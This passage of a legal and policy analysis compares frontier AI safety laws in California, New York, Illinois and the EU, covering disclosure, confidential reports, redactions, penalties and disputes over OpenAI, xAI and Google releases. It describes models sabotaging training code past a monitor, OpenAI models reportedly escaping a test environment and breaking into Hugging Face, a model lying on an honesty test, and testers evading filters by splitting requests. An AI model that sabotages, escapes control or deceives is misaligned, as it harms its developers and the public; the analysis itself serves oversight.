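| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; plans from 1 January 2028 | Rules from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

On some points, the Code is no more precise than the state laws. It requires only a "high-level description" of the safeguards for each tier, so a developer could comply using fairly general language. Signatories give their full plan to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules, but the Code's tenth commitment requires them to publish summarised versions of plans and model reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. An ordinary reader may therefore learn more from a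 document written for California, even though the European regulator receives a fuller one.

### What the public learns before release

Suppose a large developer in California starts a training run in January and finishes it in May. Its engineers begin using the model in June, outside testers get access in August, and the company offers it to customers in October.

In January, the public can read the company's general plan, but the company does not have to announce the training run, its size or the capabilities it expects the model to have. When training ends in May, it can keep the test results private. Using the model inside the company in June does not require a public report either, because the statute defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. The company sends the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risk from internal use. Giving testers access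 in August does not count as deployment, since the main purpose of the access is to evaluate the model.

The first required public document about this model is therefore the transparency report in October, nine months after training began. It is due "before, or concurrently with" release, so the company can publish it just as customers get the model. Outsiders would then have no time to read the results and object before release. If the company keeps the model for its own use, it never has to publish a report on it.

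The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment, while transparency reports cover only released models. The July draft would have partly solved this problem by requiring developers to publish their assessments of internal use, on a schedule that their plans had to specify in days. Under that draft, the public might have learned something about the model in the example by late summer. Legislators replaced this requirement with the confidential summaries.

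SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to have safety protocols in place before training started, with redacted records open to the public. Signatories to the European Code set points during development, including training, at which they run lighter tests. They can define these points by time, stage of development or amount of computing. For example, a developer might test at 10^25 operations and again each time the total doubled. A run of 2 × 10^26 operations would then include tests at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 × 10^25, giving the company five chances to notice a dangerous ability before training ended. The state laws do not require tests at any particular point in a run.

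European officials also receive the plan before release. A signatory has to confirm the plan at least two weeks before putting the model on the market, and give the AI Office access within five business days of confirming it. The office should therefore have the plan at least about a week before release, so it has time to ask questions but little time to investigate the answers.

A large developer must file a statement in New York before it develops a frontier model there. This is the closest any of the three states comes to requiring advance notice, but the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The developer renews it every two years or when that information changes, not for each training run, so no one learns of a new model from it.

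Waiting until release makes sense for some information. A developer cannot report test results before it has a model to test, and announcing a large run early would reveal its plans to competitors. Customers also cannot misuse a model before they have access to it. But thieves can steal weights as soon as they exist, and a model could get around its developer's controls while only employees are using it.

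Before a training run, a developer could publish the points at which it will test the model and the findings that would make it pause training. Neither depends on how the model turns out, and publishing both in advance would show that the developer did not choose its stopping point after seeing the results.

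## What do regulators need that the public does not get, and what may be withheld?

A developer should not publish everything it knows about its models. Full test records, for example, would include the tricks that got past its filters. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union therefore have developers send some material to officials in confidence, and let them omit other material from what they publish. The public loses little from this if someone competent reads the withheld material and can act on it. Under the state laws, often nobody outside the company has a clear right to read it.

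### What each reader does with the information

In the first section's biology trial, novices attempted a laboratory-planning task with or without a company's model. The public can check whether the company kept its promise without seeing anything that would help someone make a weapon. They need the published threshold, the result and its margin of error, and they need to know that the company installed its filters and that the outside team then failed to get past them in the promised time.

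To decide whether to believe the company, a regulator needs the underlying evidence: the participants' transcripts, the scoring rules and a list of every trial the company ran. It needs this while the company can still change its decision about the release. It also needs the power to ask questions, because the company chose what to submit.

An auditor checks the company's records against each step of the plan, for example whether the chief risk officer signed off before the release. That can mean reading internal messages and access logs. A state office has little reason to store these records, and doing so would make it a target for thieves. An auditor can read them on the company's premises and take away only the findings.

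The outside team first succeeded by splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces. The company should keep this method out of its public report for as long as other companies' models have the same weakness. A regulator could use the details to judge whether the repair was adequate, but only if it has technical staff. Otherwise it would have no use for a document that is dangerous to hold.

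For ordinary model documentation, the form in the European Commission's *Transparency Chapter of the Code of Practice* already marks whether each item is for companies that build on the model, the AI Office or national authorities. The state laws instead set the audience for whole documents. Some go on the developer's website and others go to officials. In Illinois, an auditor will see the unredacted originals starting in 2028.

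### What developers send in confidence

California's confidential channel covers companies' internal use of their models, on which the public gets no report. Under SB 53, in AGORA's copy, a large frontier developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) "a summary of any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates in writing. Cal OES's web page for the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a secure portal for these summaries and for incident reports. If a company starts using a model internally in June and releases it in October, the office could have a summary in September, before customers know that the model exists.

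Only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public-records law, so a journalist cannot obtain one by request. SB 53 lets the office and the Attorney General share incident reports and employees' reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but this provision does not cover the summaries. An official who read something alarming in a summary would have no express authority to send it to, for example, a federal laboratory that could evaluate it. The law's reporting provisions also give the office no right to see the assessment behind a summary or to demand answers about it.

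New York will require the same summaries from 1 January 2027, and its new office in the Department of Financial Services will have more control over them. A developer that wants a different schedule needs the office's agreement, and Davis Wright Tremaine already advises companies to consider negotiating one that lets them report less often. According to the text from the New York State Senate, the office may share summaries with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. The office may also consider new reporting rules, including one requiring developers to send it their plans. New York also exempts the summaries from public-records requests, but the exemption cites section 1421 of the act, while the duty to send them is in section 1422. This looks like a mistake made in rearranging California's text. Illinois also requires the state's agreement to a different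 schedule, but its sharing clause, like California's, omits the summaries.

New York's other filing, the disclosure statement, identifies the developer and contains no safety evidence. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a privately held company lists everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did in the past five years, while a publicly traded one lists only holders of 50 percent or more. Each company also names three contacts for government inquiries and pays a share of the office's costs. Failing to file, or to correct false information, can cost $1,000 a day. Over a full year that is $365,000, less than 0.1 percent of the lowest revenue that makes a developer "large".

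The statement gives officials people to contact, and the department may make good use of them. In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, Vivek Mohan of the law firm Gibson Dunn predicts a "supervisory mindset" close to a banking regulator's. Bank supervisors question firms routinely, but the act makes the contacts responsible for receiving inquiries and sets no deadline for answering them.

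The European Model Report comes much closer to what a regulator needs. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the Code of Practice, commits signatories to give the AI Office every test result relevant to large-scale risks and to explain how they ran and scored each test. They also describe the limitations of their safeguards, the access they gave to outside testers, and how they plan to develop the model over the next six months. They may redact only what national security laws require.

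They also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random selection stops a company from picking flattering examples, but if a model did something dangerous in 5 percent of its runs, five samples would miss it 77 percent of the time (0.95^5). Sixty samples would miss it about 5 percent of the time. The AI Office's right to ask for more samples therefore matters at least as much as the five-sample minimum.

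Developers submit the report through EU SEND, a platform the European Commission runs to keep the contents confidential, and Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect any trade secrets they receive. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand further information and access to the models, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

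The Model Report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market. It can arrive up to 15 business days later if the AI Office has received an interim version and considers that the developer is acting in good faith, so customers may have the model before officials have the full evidence. A developer doesn't have to submit a Model Report for a model it never puts on the European market, however much it uses the model internally. The American summaries do cover such models, but in far less detail.

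Officials also need enough staff to review what they receive. In 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff.

### What a report on internal use should contain

None of the three state laws specifies what a summary of internal-use risk must contain, so a developer could send one page or fifty. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose four categories of information. Their proposal covers any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as writing training code or generating training data, even if customers can use the same model. This is sensible because a model that is harmless in a customer's chat window could do serious damage if it had access to its successor's training code.

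| Category | Examples | Benefit of disclosure | Risk of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; scores on tests of AI research; share of computing they use | Outsiders can see jumps in ability and how fast the company is automating its research | Reveals strategy and may push rivals to speed up |
| Usage | Tasks; how long models work without human steering; share of training-code changes that an expert reviews | Shows where an accident could do most damage | Reveals valuable working methods; draws criticism of weak oversight |
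| Safety mitigations | Monitoring; human approval; attempts by staff to defeat the safeguards | Gives assurance and lets experts find weaknesses | Helps an attacker, or the model itself, get around the safeguards |
| Governance | Banned uses; who has access; planned responses to worrying behaviour | Shows whether the company has prepared for the main dangers | Discourages self-scrutiny; lets companies justify poor practice by pointing to worse rivals |

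Charnock and colleagues think most of the risks of disclosure are manageable if a developer publishes a short general report and gives the details to regulators or trusted outside experts. The argument is strongest for computing. If a company announced that its internal models' share of its computing had risen from 20 to 60 percent, competitors might shift their own resources to keep up, which would make everyone less safe. The company could report the same figure privately to a regulator without setting off this race.

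Some evidence suggests that confidential scrutiny improves safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of the classifiers that detect dangerous requests. The testers found several ways past them, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the classifiers. This supports giving governments access to systems more than giving them written summaries, because the testers found the flaws by attacking the classifiers directly.

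Reputation is harder to protect because, as Charnock and colleagues concede, a regulator may still dislike what it reads in a confidential report. But a regulator's disapproval is one of the reasons to have the report, so it hardly counts as a harm to society.

For developers unwilling to answer every question, the paper picks out four as the most useful for the burden involved. They cover which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it would respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from its public models', what safeguards it has, and what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews. The last is especially valuable because the answer is a number. An official would learn a great deal from a fall from 90 to 30 percent in a year, even without seeing any of the code.

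Charnock and colleagues recommend a report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. They prefer a separate document to a chapter in a system card. A system card appears only with a release and may leave out internal work that did not contribute to the released model.

They argue, less convincingly, that developers have little incentive to mislead because their reports create a written record that others could later hold against them. This deterrent works only if someone can eventually compare the record with the facts, which is difficult when the report is confidential and the reader has no right to the evidence. They accept that reports are hard to verify, and they call for more outside oversight.

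### What a safety case would add

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators of British nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms write them for their regulators. A safety case has to show how the results lead to the conclusion, while a summary may give only the conclusion and some of the results.

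Suppose a company lets an unreleased model write training code and worries that the model might hide a flaw in it. The company's summary to the state reads, "Our monitoring catches 97 percent of hidden flaws, and we judge the risk to be low." To turn this into a safety case, the company has to explain what it does after the monitor catches a flaw. If it shuts the model down at the first catch, a flaw gets through only if the monitor misses the first attempt, which has a 3 percent chance of happening. If staff delete the bad code and let the model continue, and it tries 100 times, the chance that at least one flaw gets through is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95 percent.

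The 97 percent figure is true in both situations, so an official with only the summary would not know which one applied. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and that the model tried as hard to hide flaws during the test as it would in real work. A good safety case would state both assumptions and give evidence for them, and a critic could then challenge either one.

A safety case also makes it clearer when a report is out of date. Charnock and colleagues discuss a proposal that developers update their reports whenever a change invalidates the published safety case, with more detail for larger increases in risk. For example, a new version of the model that was better at hiding flaws would require a new report, while a quarter without changes would need only a short confirmation. Developers would still have to report new sensitive uses that the existing argument seems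 to cover, since otherwise they alone would decide whether it does.

The European Model Report already works partly this way. A signatory must justify why a model's risks are acceptable, list conditions that would undermine that justification, and update the report if one of them occurs. The state laws require nothing similar. But the company that writes a safety case wants to use its model, and readers who lack time or skill can miss a bad assumption in a long, well-organised argument.

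### Reasons for secrecy and the rule on redactions

All three state laws let a developer redact what it publishes when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Public safety is a strong reason to withhold some test results. Detailed results from a biology test could show an attacker which model to use and which steps of a project that model handles well.

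Trade secrets are a harder case. A competitor gains little from learning that a company treats control of three simulated networks out of ten as dangerous, but it could gain a lot from the tools and instructions that engineers used to get the model's best performance. The same techniques could improve a product. Readers need those details to judge whether the test was thorough, so the commercial and public interests conflict.

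A developer that redacts something must describe what kind of redaction it made and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. For example, a developer might write, "We removed two paragraphs on how testers got past our filters, because other companies' models have the same weakness." That is more useful than writing only "confidential business information," which explains almost nothing.

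In a Cybersecurity Law Report article, Marian Waldmann Agarwal of Morrison Foerster expects developers to redact their plans more heavily than their transparency reports, because the plans deal more with risk assessment and cybersecurity. That would be unfortunate, since the plans contain the developers' promises. Readers can still check whether a company acted on a test result if it redacts the test questions, but they can't tell what it promised if it redacts the threshold.

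The rule also has a large gap, because it applies only to redactions. A company that leaves an awkward trial out of its summary has redacted nothing, so it doesn't have to describe the omission or keep an unredacted version. The ban on materially misleading statements would catch only some of these omissions. Readers can at least see that something is missing from a redacted document, so a document with no redactions may be less open than one with several.

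### Who can test a redaction

The public can read the justification for a redaction but cannot compare it with the missing text. Under New York's original RAISE Act, the attorney general and the state's homeland security division could make that comparison because they could see the unredacted plan on request, according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*. The amended act dropped this right of access, though the new office might be able to restore it by rule. California's publication and redaction rules never included such a right.

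In Illinois, an auditor will be able to check a company's redactions. The act, as the Illinois General Assembly published it, gives the auditor unredacted versions of all the published documents. The audit covers compliance with the whole section on safety plans, including its redaction rule, so the auditor should be checking whether each redaction was necessary. The company may require the auditor to work on its premises and may forbid note-taking.

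But the company can redact the audit report before publishing it, and state officials get the same redacted version. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the original. Yet the act exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters seem to have expected officials to hold one occasionally. If an auditor concluded that the company had no good reason to hide a threshold, officials would learn of that conclusion only if the company left the passage unredacted.

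The AI Office in Brussels is in a better position because it can compare any public summary with the full Model Report. But its ability to correct the summary is limited, because the Code requires publication only as far as necessary to assess or reduce risk.

The remaining route to the unredacted plan is a lawsuit, in which a judge could order the developer to produce it. The five-year retention rule means it should still exist, but if the five years run from publication, a company could destroy the unredacted version of a January 2026 plan in January 2031. That may be too early for a dispute over a harm that develops slowly.

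A better rule would let a named state official inspect any unredacted original on request. The official could read it on the company's premises, as auditors in Illinois may have to, so the state would not create another copy that could be stolen.

### A reason not to look

The state laws require developers to submit a summary of "any assessment" of the risk from internal use, but this duty does not require them to make one. Suppose one company runs six assessments in three months, and two show that its monitoring missed dangerous behaviour. It sends the state six summaries, two of which may lead to difficult questions or be used as evidence in court. A rival uses a similar model just as heavily but runs no assessments. On the most natural reading of the laws, the rival has nothing to send and has broken no reporting rule.

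Charnock and colleagues similarly worry that public reporting on governance may discourage companies from examining their own practices closely, since they would have to disclose what they found. They do not measure how strong this effect is. Confidentiality should weaken it, because only a few officials would see a bad result. Companies also have their own reasons to find out whether a model is sabotaging their code.

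The published plan also provides some protection, because a company that promises quarterly assessments has to carry them out and send a summary of each. But the company then faces the same incentive earlier, when it decides how much to promise.

A legislature could fix this by requiring an assessment before a developer begins extensive internal use and at regular intervals afterwards. The European Code already has signatories run lighter tests throughout a model's development. A smaller change would be to require any developer that assessed nothing in a quarter to sign a statement saying so and listing the unreleased models its staff had used. New York's office could probably require this under its power to add reporting rules. California's Office of Emergency Services has no such general power, so the state legislature would have to amend the law.

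## How does publishing a plan make it enforceable?

A large frontier developer in California breaks the law if it doesn't follow its published safety plan. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, section 22757.12(a) requires the developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" the plan. Before 1 January 2026, a company that ignored its plan mostly risked criticism. Since then, the state's Attorney General has been able to sue for a penalty, although no court appears to have imposed one yet.

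### From a promise to a duty

SB 53 requires a company to follow the safety plan it publishes, but the company decides what to promise in it. The invented company in the first section promised that an outside team would attack its filters for 200 hours before release. No California statute sets that number, but the company would violate SB 53 if it released the model after only 120 hours of testing. A rival that had promised 50 hours could lawfully release its model once those hours were complete.

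Publishing a plan gives the Attorney General a fixed text to compare with the company's conduct. Since companies can revise their plans, the relevant text is the version in force when the company acted.

SB 53 requires a developer to follow the document it publishes as its frontier AI framework, but not any other safety policies it may have. Anthropic, for example, wrote a separate document to comply with the law, so promises that appear only in its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy may not bind it in the same way.

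SB 53's penalty section applies only to large frontier developers. It sets no fine for a smaller developer that fails to report on its model or makes a false statement about catastrophic risk, so the state would have to rely on some other law. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, or where federal law pre-empts it.

### Breaking the plan and misdescribing it

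SB 53 treats breaking a plan and making a false statement about it as separate violations. If the company releases its model after 120 hours of attacks, fewer than its plan requires, and reports 120 hours, it has broken its plan but told the truth. If it reports 200 hours, it has also made a false statement about its compliance.

A company can also follow its plan and still mislead people about catastrophic risk. Suppose it completes the 200 hours, installs the filters and gets the chief risk officer's signature, then announces that its biology trial "found no sign that the model helps novices". In fact, it installed the filters because the trial could not rule out a dangerous effect.

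The ban should also cover blog posts, interviews and answers to journalists, because it is not limited to formal documents. It applies only to statements that are "materially" false or misleading. A wrong date for a committee meeting would probably not count, but 80 missing hours of testing probably would.

A developer has a defence only if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose the chief risk officer reported 200 hours because a contractor's log wrongly recorded that number. If the officer believed the log and had no reason to doubt it, the defence should succeed. If the log showed the team working 30 hours in a single day and nobody asked why, the officer may have been honest but was not reasonable.

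This defence applies only to the subdivision on false statements. The duty to comply with the plan is in a different subdivision, so the company with the faulty log is still in breach, although a court might set a lower penalty because the amount depends on the severity of the violation. Similarly, a company that sincerely misreads its own plan may have a defence for claiming that it complied, but not for breaching the plan.

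### Who can sue, and for how much

| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Powers in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Attorney General only | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, amended RAISE Act | Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for a later one | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2026 |

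Section 22757.15 sets California's maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, and the law firm O'Melveny gives the same figure. Some summaries say $10 million, possibly because New York's original RAISE Act set that maximum for a first violation. In Illinois, no developer can yet violate the duty to have a plan, because it does not begin until 2028.

SB 53 does not define what counts as one violation. If a company released three models without running a test it had promised, the state could reasonably count three violations. It would have more trouble counting each day that one model stayed on sale as a separate violation, because the statute ties the penalty to severity and does not mention daily fines.

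SB 53's penalty section also gives the Attorney General no express power to stop a release. The European Commission can fine a developer and order it to restrict or withdraw a model. But the Commission enforces the AI Act's duties to assess and reduce risk, rather than a duty to follow every sentence of a plan. If a developer broke a commitment in its plan, that would be evidence that it had neglected those duties, but the developer could respond that it had reduced the risk another way.

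### Whether the penalties are large enough to deter

A purely financial calculation favours compliance only if the size of the fine, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, is greater than the gain from the breach:

*chance of penalty × size of penalty > gain from breach*

The chance of a penalty is the product of several chances. Suppose outsiders have a 50 percent chance of noticing a breach, the enforcer acts on 20 percent of the breaches they notice, and it wins half of those cases. The company then has a 5 percent chance of paying a fine (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5). If that fine is the maximum of $1 million, the company's expected cost is $50,000.

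If the company skips the 200 hours of attacks, it can release its model about eight days earlier. If the model brings in an extra $2 million of profit a day that would otherwise go to rivals, the company gains about $16.7 million. A $1 million fine would not outweigh that gain, even if the company were certain to be fined.

A company gains much more from breaking its plan if the plan forbids the release altogether. A company that spent $300 million on a training run presumably expects to earn at least that much from the model. California's maximum penalty of $1 million is a third of 1 percent of what the run cost.

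For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum European fine is $600 million. If the chance of paying it is the same 5 percent, the expected fine is $30 million.

| Breach | Gain | Expected fine, California | Expected fine, EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping the 200-hour attack | $16.7 million | $50,000 | $30 million |
| Releasing a model the plan forbids | $300 million | $50,000 | $30 million |

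The European fine would deter the shortcut, but it would deter the forbidden release only if the chance of paying rose above 50 percent. These fines are maximums, and a regulator might well ask for less. For a company with $500 million in turnover, 3 percent is $15 million, so the cap's €15 million minimum would usually apply.

Gallagher makes the same objection to California's cap in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, citing Anthropic's reported revenue of nearly $20 billion a year. At that rate, the company would take in $1 million every 26 minutes. The vetoed SB 1047 would have tied the largest fines to the cost of the computing used for training. A first violation that caused or threatened serious harm could have brought a fine of up to 10 percent of that cost, or $30 million for a $300 million run.

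A company that breaks its plan risks more than a fine. A lawsuit lets the state demand internal documents, takes up executives' time and may worry business customers. If a public finding of breach led a company with $20 billion in revenue to lose 1 percent of it, the loss would be $200 million, far more than the fine. So even a small penalty can matter if it comes with an authoritative judgement that the company broke its plan. But someone has to bring a case, and the plan has to be clear enough for a court to reach that judgement.

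### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public accusation that a company had violated SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) classifies the model as "High" in cybersecurity under the company's safety plan, the Preparedness Framework, which no earlier OpenAI model had been. The "High" classification applies to models that remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating an attack on a reasonably well-defended target from start to finish.

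OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having a High capability because it could not rule this out, though it did not claim to have proved it. It had set thresholds on three kinds of test, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all of them. In one, the model tried to break into simulated networks and succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 of 15 for GPT-5.2-Codex.

To guard against misuse by customers, the company then trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations and required some users to verify their identities. The dispute concerns a different safeguard. When OpenAI uses a model rated High on a large scale internally, its framework also calls for protections against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. A model that is good at breaking into networks could also be good at escaping its developer's controls.

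The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that the High classification triggered this requirement and that OpenAI did not appear to have met it. In the system card, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use was asynchronous, so it might detect harmful behaviour only after it had occurred. The company also wrote that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks.

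OpenAI answered that the requirement did not apply. It wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that any model with High cybersecurity capability needed these safeguards for internal use. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when that capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It promised to clarify this in future versions.

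An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was confident it had complied with SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The spokesperson said the model had not shown long-range autonomy on proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked this autonomy, since an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if OpenAI found its own rules unclear, it should have clarified them before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, did not think the wording was ambiguous. According to Gallagher, who presents the Midas Project's findings, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

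The system card contains mixed evidence on the model's autonomy. OpenAI wrote that the results on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". American government testers found that the model was still making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours. But it solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that the security firm Irregular gave it. OpenAI also admitted that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes.

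That admission weakens OpenAI's position, even if its reading of the framework is correct. The company reasoned that it had to take precautions for cybersecurity because it could not rule out a dangerous ability. For autonomy, its tests were weaker, but it treated the absence of evidence as reason enough to skip the precautions. If it had applied its cybersecurity standard to autonomy, it would probably have needed the safeguards under either reading of the framework.

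A court would still find it hard to decide how to read ambiguous wording in a plan. In contract cases, judges often interpret an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it, which here would be OpenAI. But judges are also reluctant to punish someone for breaking an unclear rule, and applying that approach to safety plans would reward companies for writing vaguely. A safety plan resembles both a contract and a penal rule, and no court appears to have decided which approach to take.

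The claim that OpenAI made a false statement looks weaker than the claim that it broke its plan. The company published its interpretation and the limits of its tests along with the model, so readers could see what it had and had not done. It might also qualify for the good-faith defence because it believed it had complied. Neither point would excuse a breach of the plan if a court adopted the Midas Project's reading.

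The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny any investigation. It does not appear to have since announced any action over GPT-5.3-Codex.

The same safeguard came up again in July 2026, after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models had worked independently for days. If so, OpenAI could hardly argue that they lacked long-range autonomy. Several experts also believed the models had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

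This threshold is open to dispute too. One version requires a model to find previously unknown security flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws in this attack may not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models had met the threshold. It said it was conducting a review with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

Nolan's July article describes the Preparedness Framework as voluntary, while the February one describes OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding in California. Both can be true of different parts of the company's promises. OpenAI chose to write the framework, but California can enforce it to the extent that it is the plan OpenAI published under SB 53. A lawsuit over the framework would first have to establish that it is the published plan.

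### xAI's honesty threshold and Google's Deep Think

A published numerical threshold can make a breach easier to spot, because anyone can compare it with a model's score. In August 2025 xAI published a plan that, in Gallagher's account, barred the company from deploying any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent.

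xAI replied that the threshold did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher objects that the risk of losing control of a model may be greater when it acts as an agent, carrying out a series of steps on a computer, as coding models often do. xAI's argument would be stronger if its plan had made an exception for coding models before the release. SB 53 cannot settle this dispute, because the release came several months before the law took effect.

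xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 percent, just within the limit. Even a precise number leaves some doubt when a result is this close. On a test with 1,000 independent questions, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points either way, so the model's true rate could be above 50 percent. xAI's plan would need a "cannot rule out" rule, like the invented company's, to make this a breach.

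Google's dispute depends on a fact that only the company could confirm. In its plan, Google promises new safety evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released an update to Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on difficult problems. The update scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

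When the Midas Project asked for the new evaluations, a Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had confirmed through further safety evaluations that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model all along.

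If Gallagher is right, customers had a new frontier model for seven days before Google published a report on it, although SB 53 requires the report by the time of release. If the spokesperson is right, Google's plan may still have required new evaluations, since the score had more than doubled. Google says it ran them, which would satisfy a promise to evaluate. But if the update was a "substantially modified" version of the old model, Google also had a duty to publish the results.

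The spokesperson's answers could also matter in court. If the first answer was wrong and material to how Google managed catastrophic risk, it might fall under the ban on false statements. The defence would probably protect a spokesperson who had reasonably relied on the company's engineers. Outsiders cannot settle any of this with a benchmark score, and the Attorney General would have to ask Google which model it had been running.

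### What California's Attorney General has done

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and served the company with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, at the end of that month (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). His office added that it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

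California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring, while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". This closely resembles an accusation of breaking a safety plan and misdescribing it. But the complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

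Those older laws have some advantages for the state. They let a court order a company to change its conduct, while SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines. The unfair competition law also covers misleading statements in general, so the state need not show that a promise appeared in a frontier AI framework or that a risk was catastrophic as SB 53 defines it. Its civil penalty is only $2,500 per violation, but if a court counts each person misled as a separate violation, misleading 400 people would bring penalties equal to one maximum fine under SB 53.

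Publishing a safety promise can have legal consequences under laws other than SB 53, and could even before SB 53 existed. A company that says nothing about its testing gives the state fewer statements to challenge. SB 53 reduces this advantage of silence by requiring large developers to publish a plan, although they can still keep it vague.

The investigation also suggests that even an Attorney General with subpoena powers may struggle to get evidence. Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen outside communications. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports these allegations, which no court has yet ruled on.

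Bonta is building his office's expertise through a programme for AI oversight and accountability, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. Staff who can read a system card critically should make the state more likely to notice a breach and more likely to win. If they doubled both probabilities in the deterrence calculation, and the state still acted on a fifth of the breaches it noticed, the chance of a penalty would rise from 5 to 20 percent, but the expected fine would still be only $200,000.

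Private groups cannot sue for SB 53's penalty, but some are suing under California's unfair competition law instead. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits ask a San Francisco court for orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. SB 53 does not block such a suit because it leaves existing legal remedies in place. However, the unfair competition law requires private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct.

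As of early December 2026, neither California nor the European Commission appears to have penalized a developer for breaking a safety plan. By then, the Commission had held its power to fine developers of general-purpose models for only four months, and California had held its own for eleven.

### How securities law treats the same statements

A company that sells shares to the public faces a stricter rule about false statements. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. The disclosure appeared in an amended S-1, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before a public offering. The threshold applies if the company observes or expects the acceleration. Anthropic said it was relying on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in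 current models.

Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors who buy shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement contained a material falsehood or a misleading omission. The company is liable even if it acted in good faith, which would be a defence under SB 53. Damages depend mainly on how far the shares fall. If investors bought $10 billion of shares and lost 5 percent when the truth came out, they could claim up to $500 million, or 500 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation.

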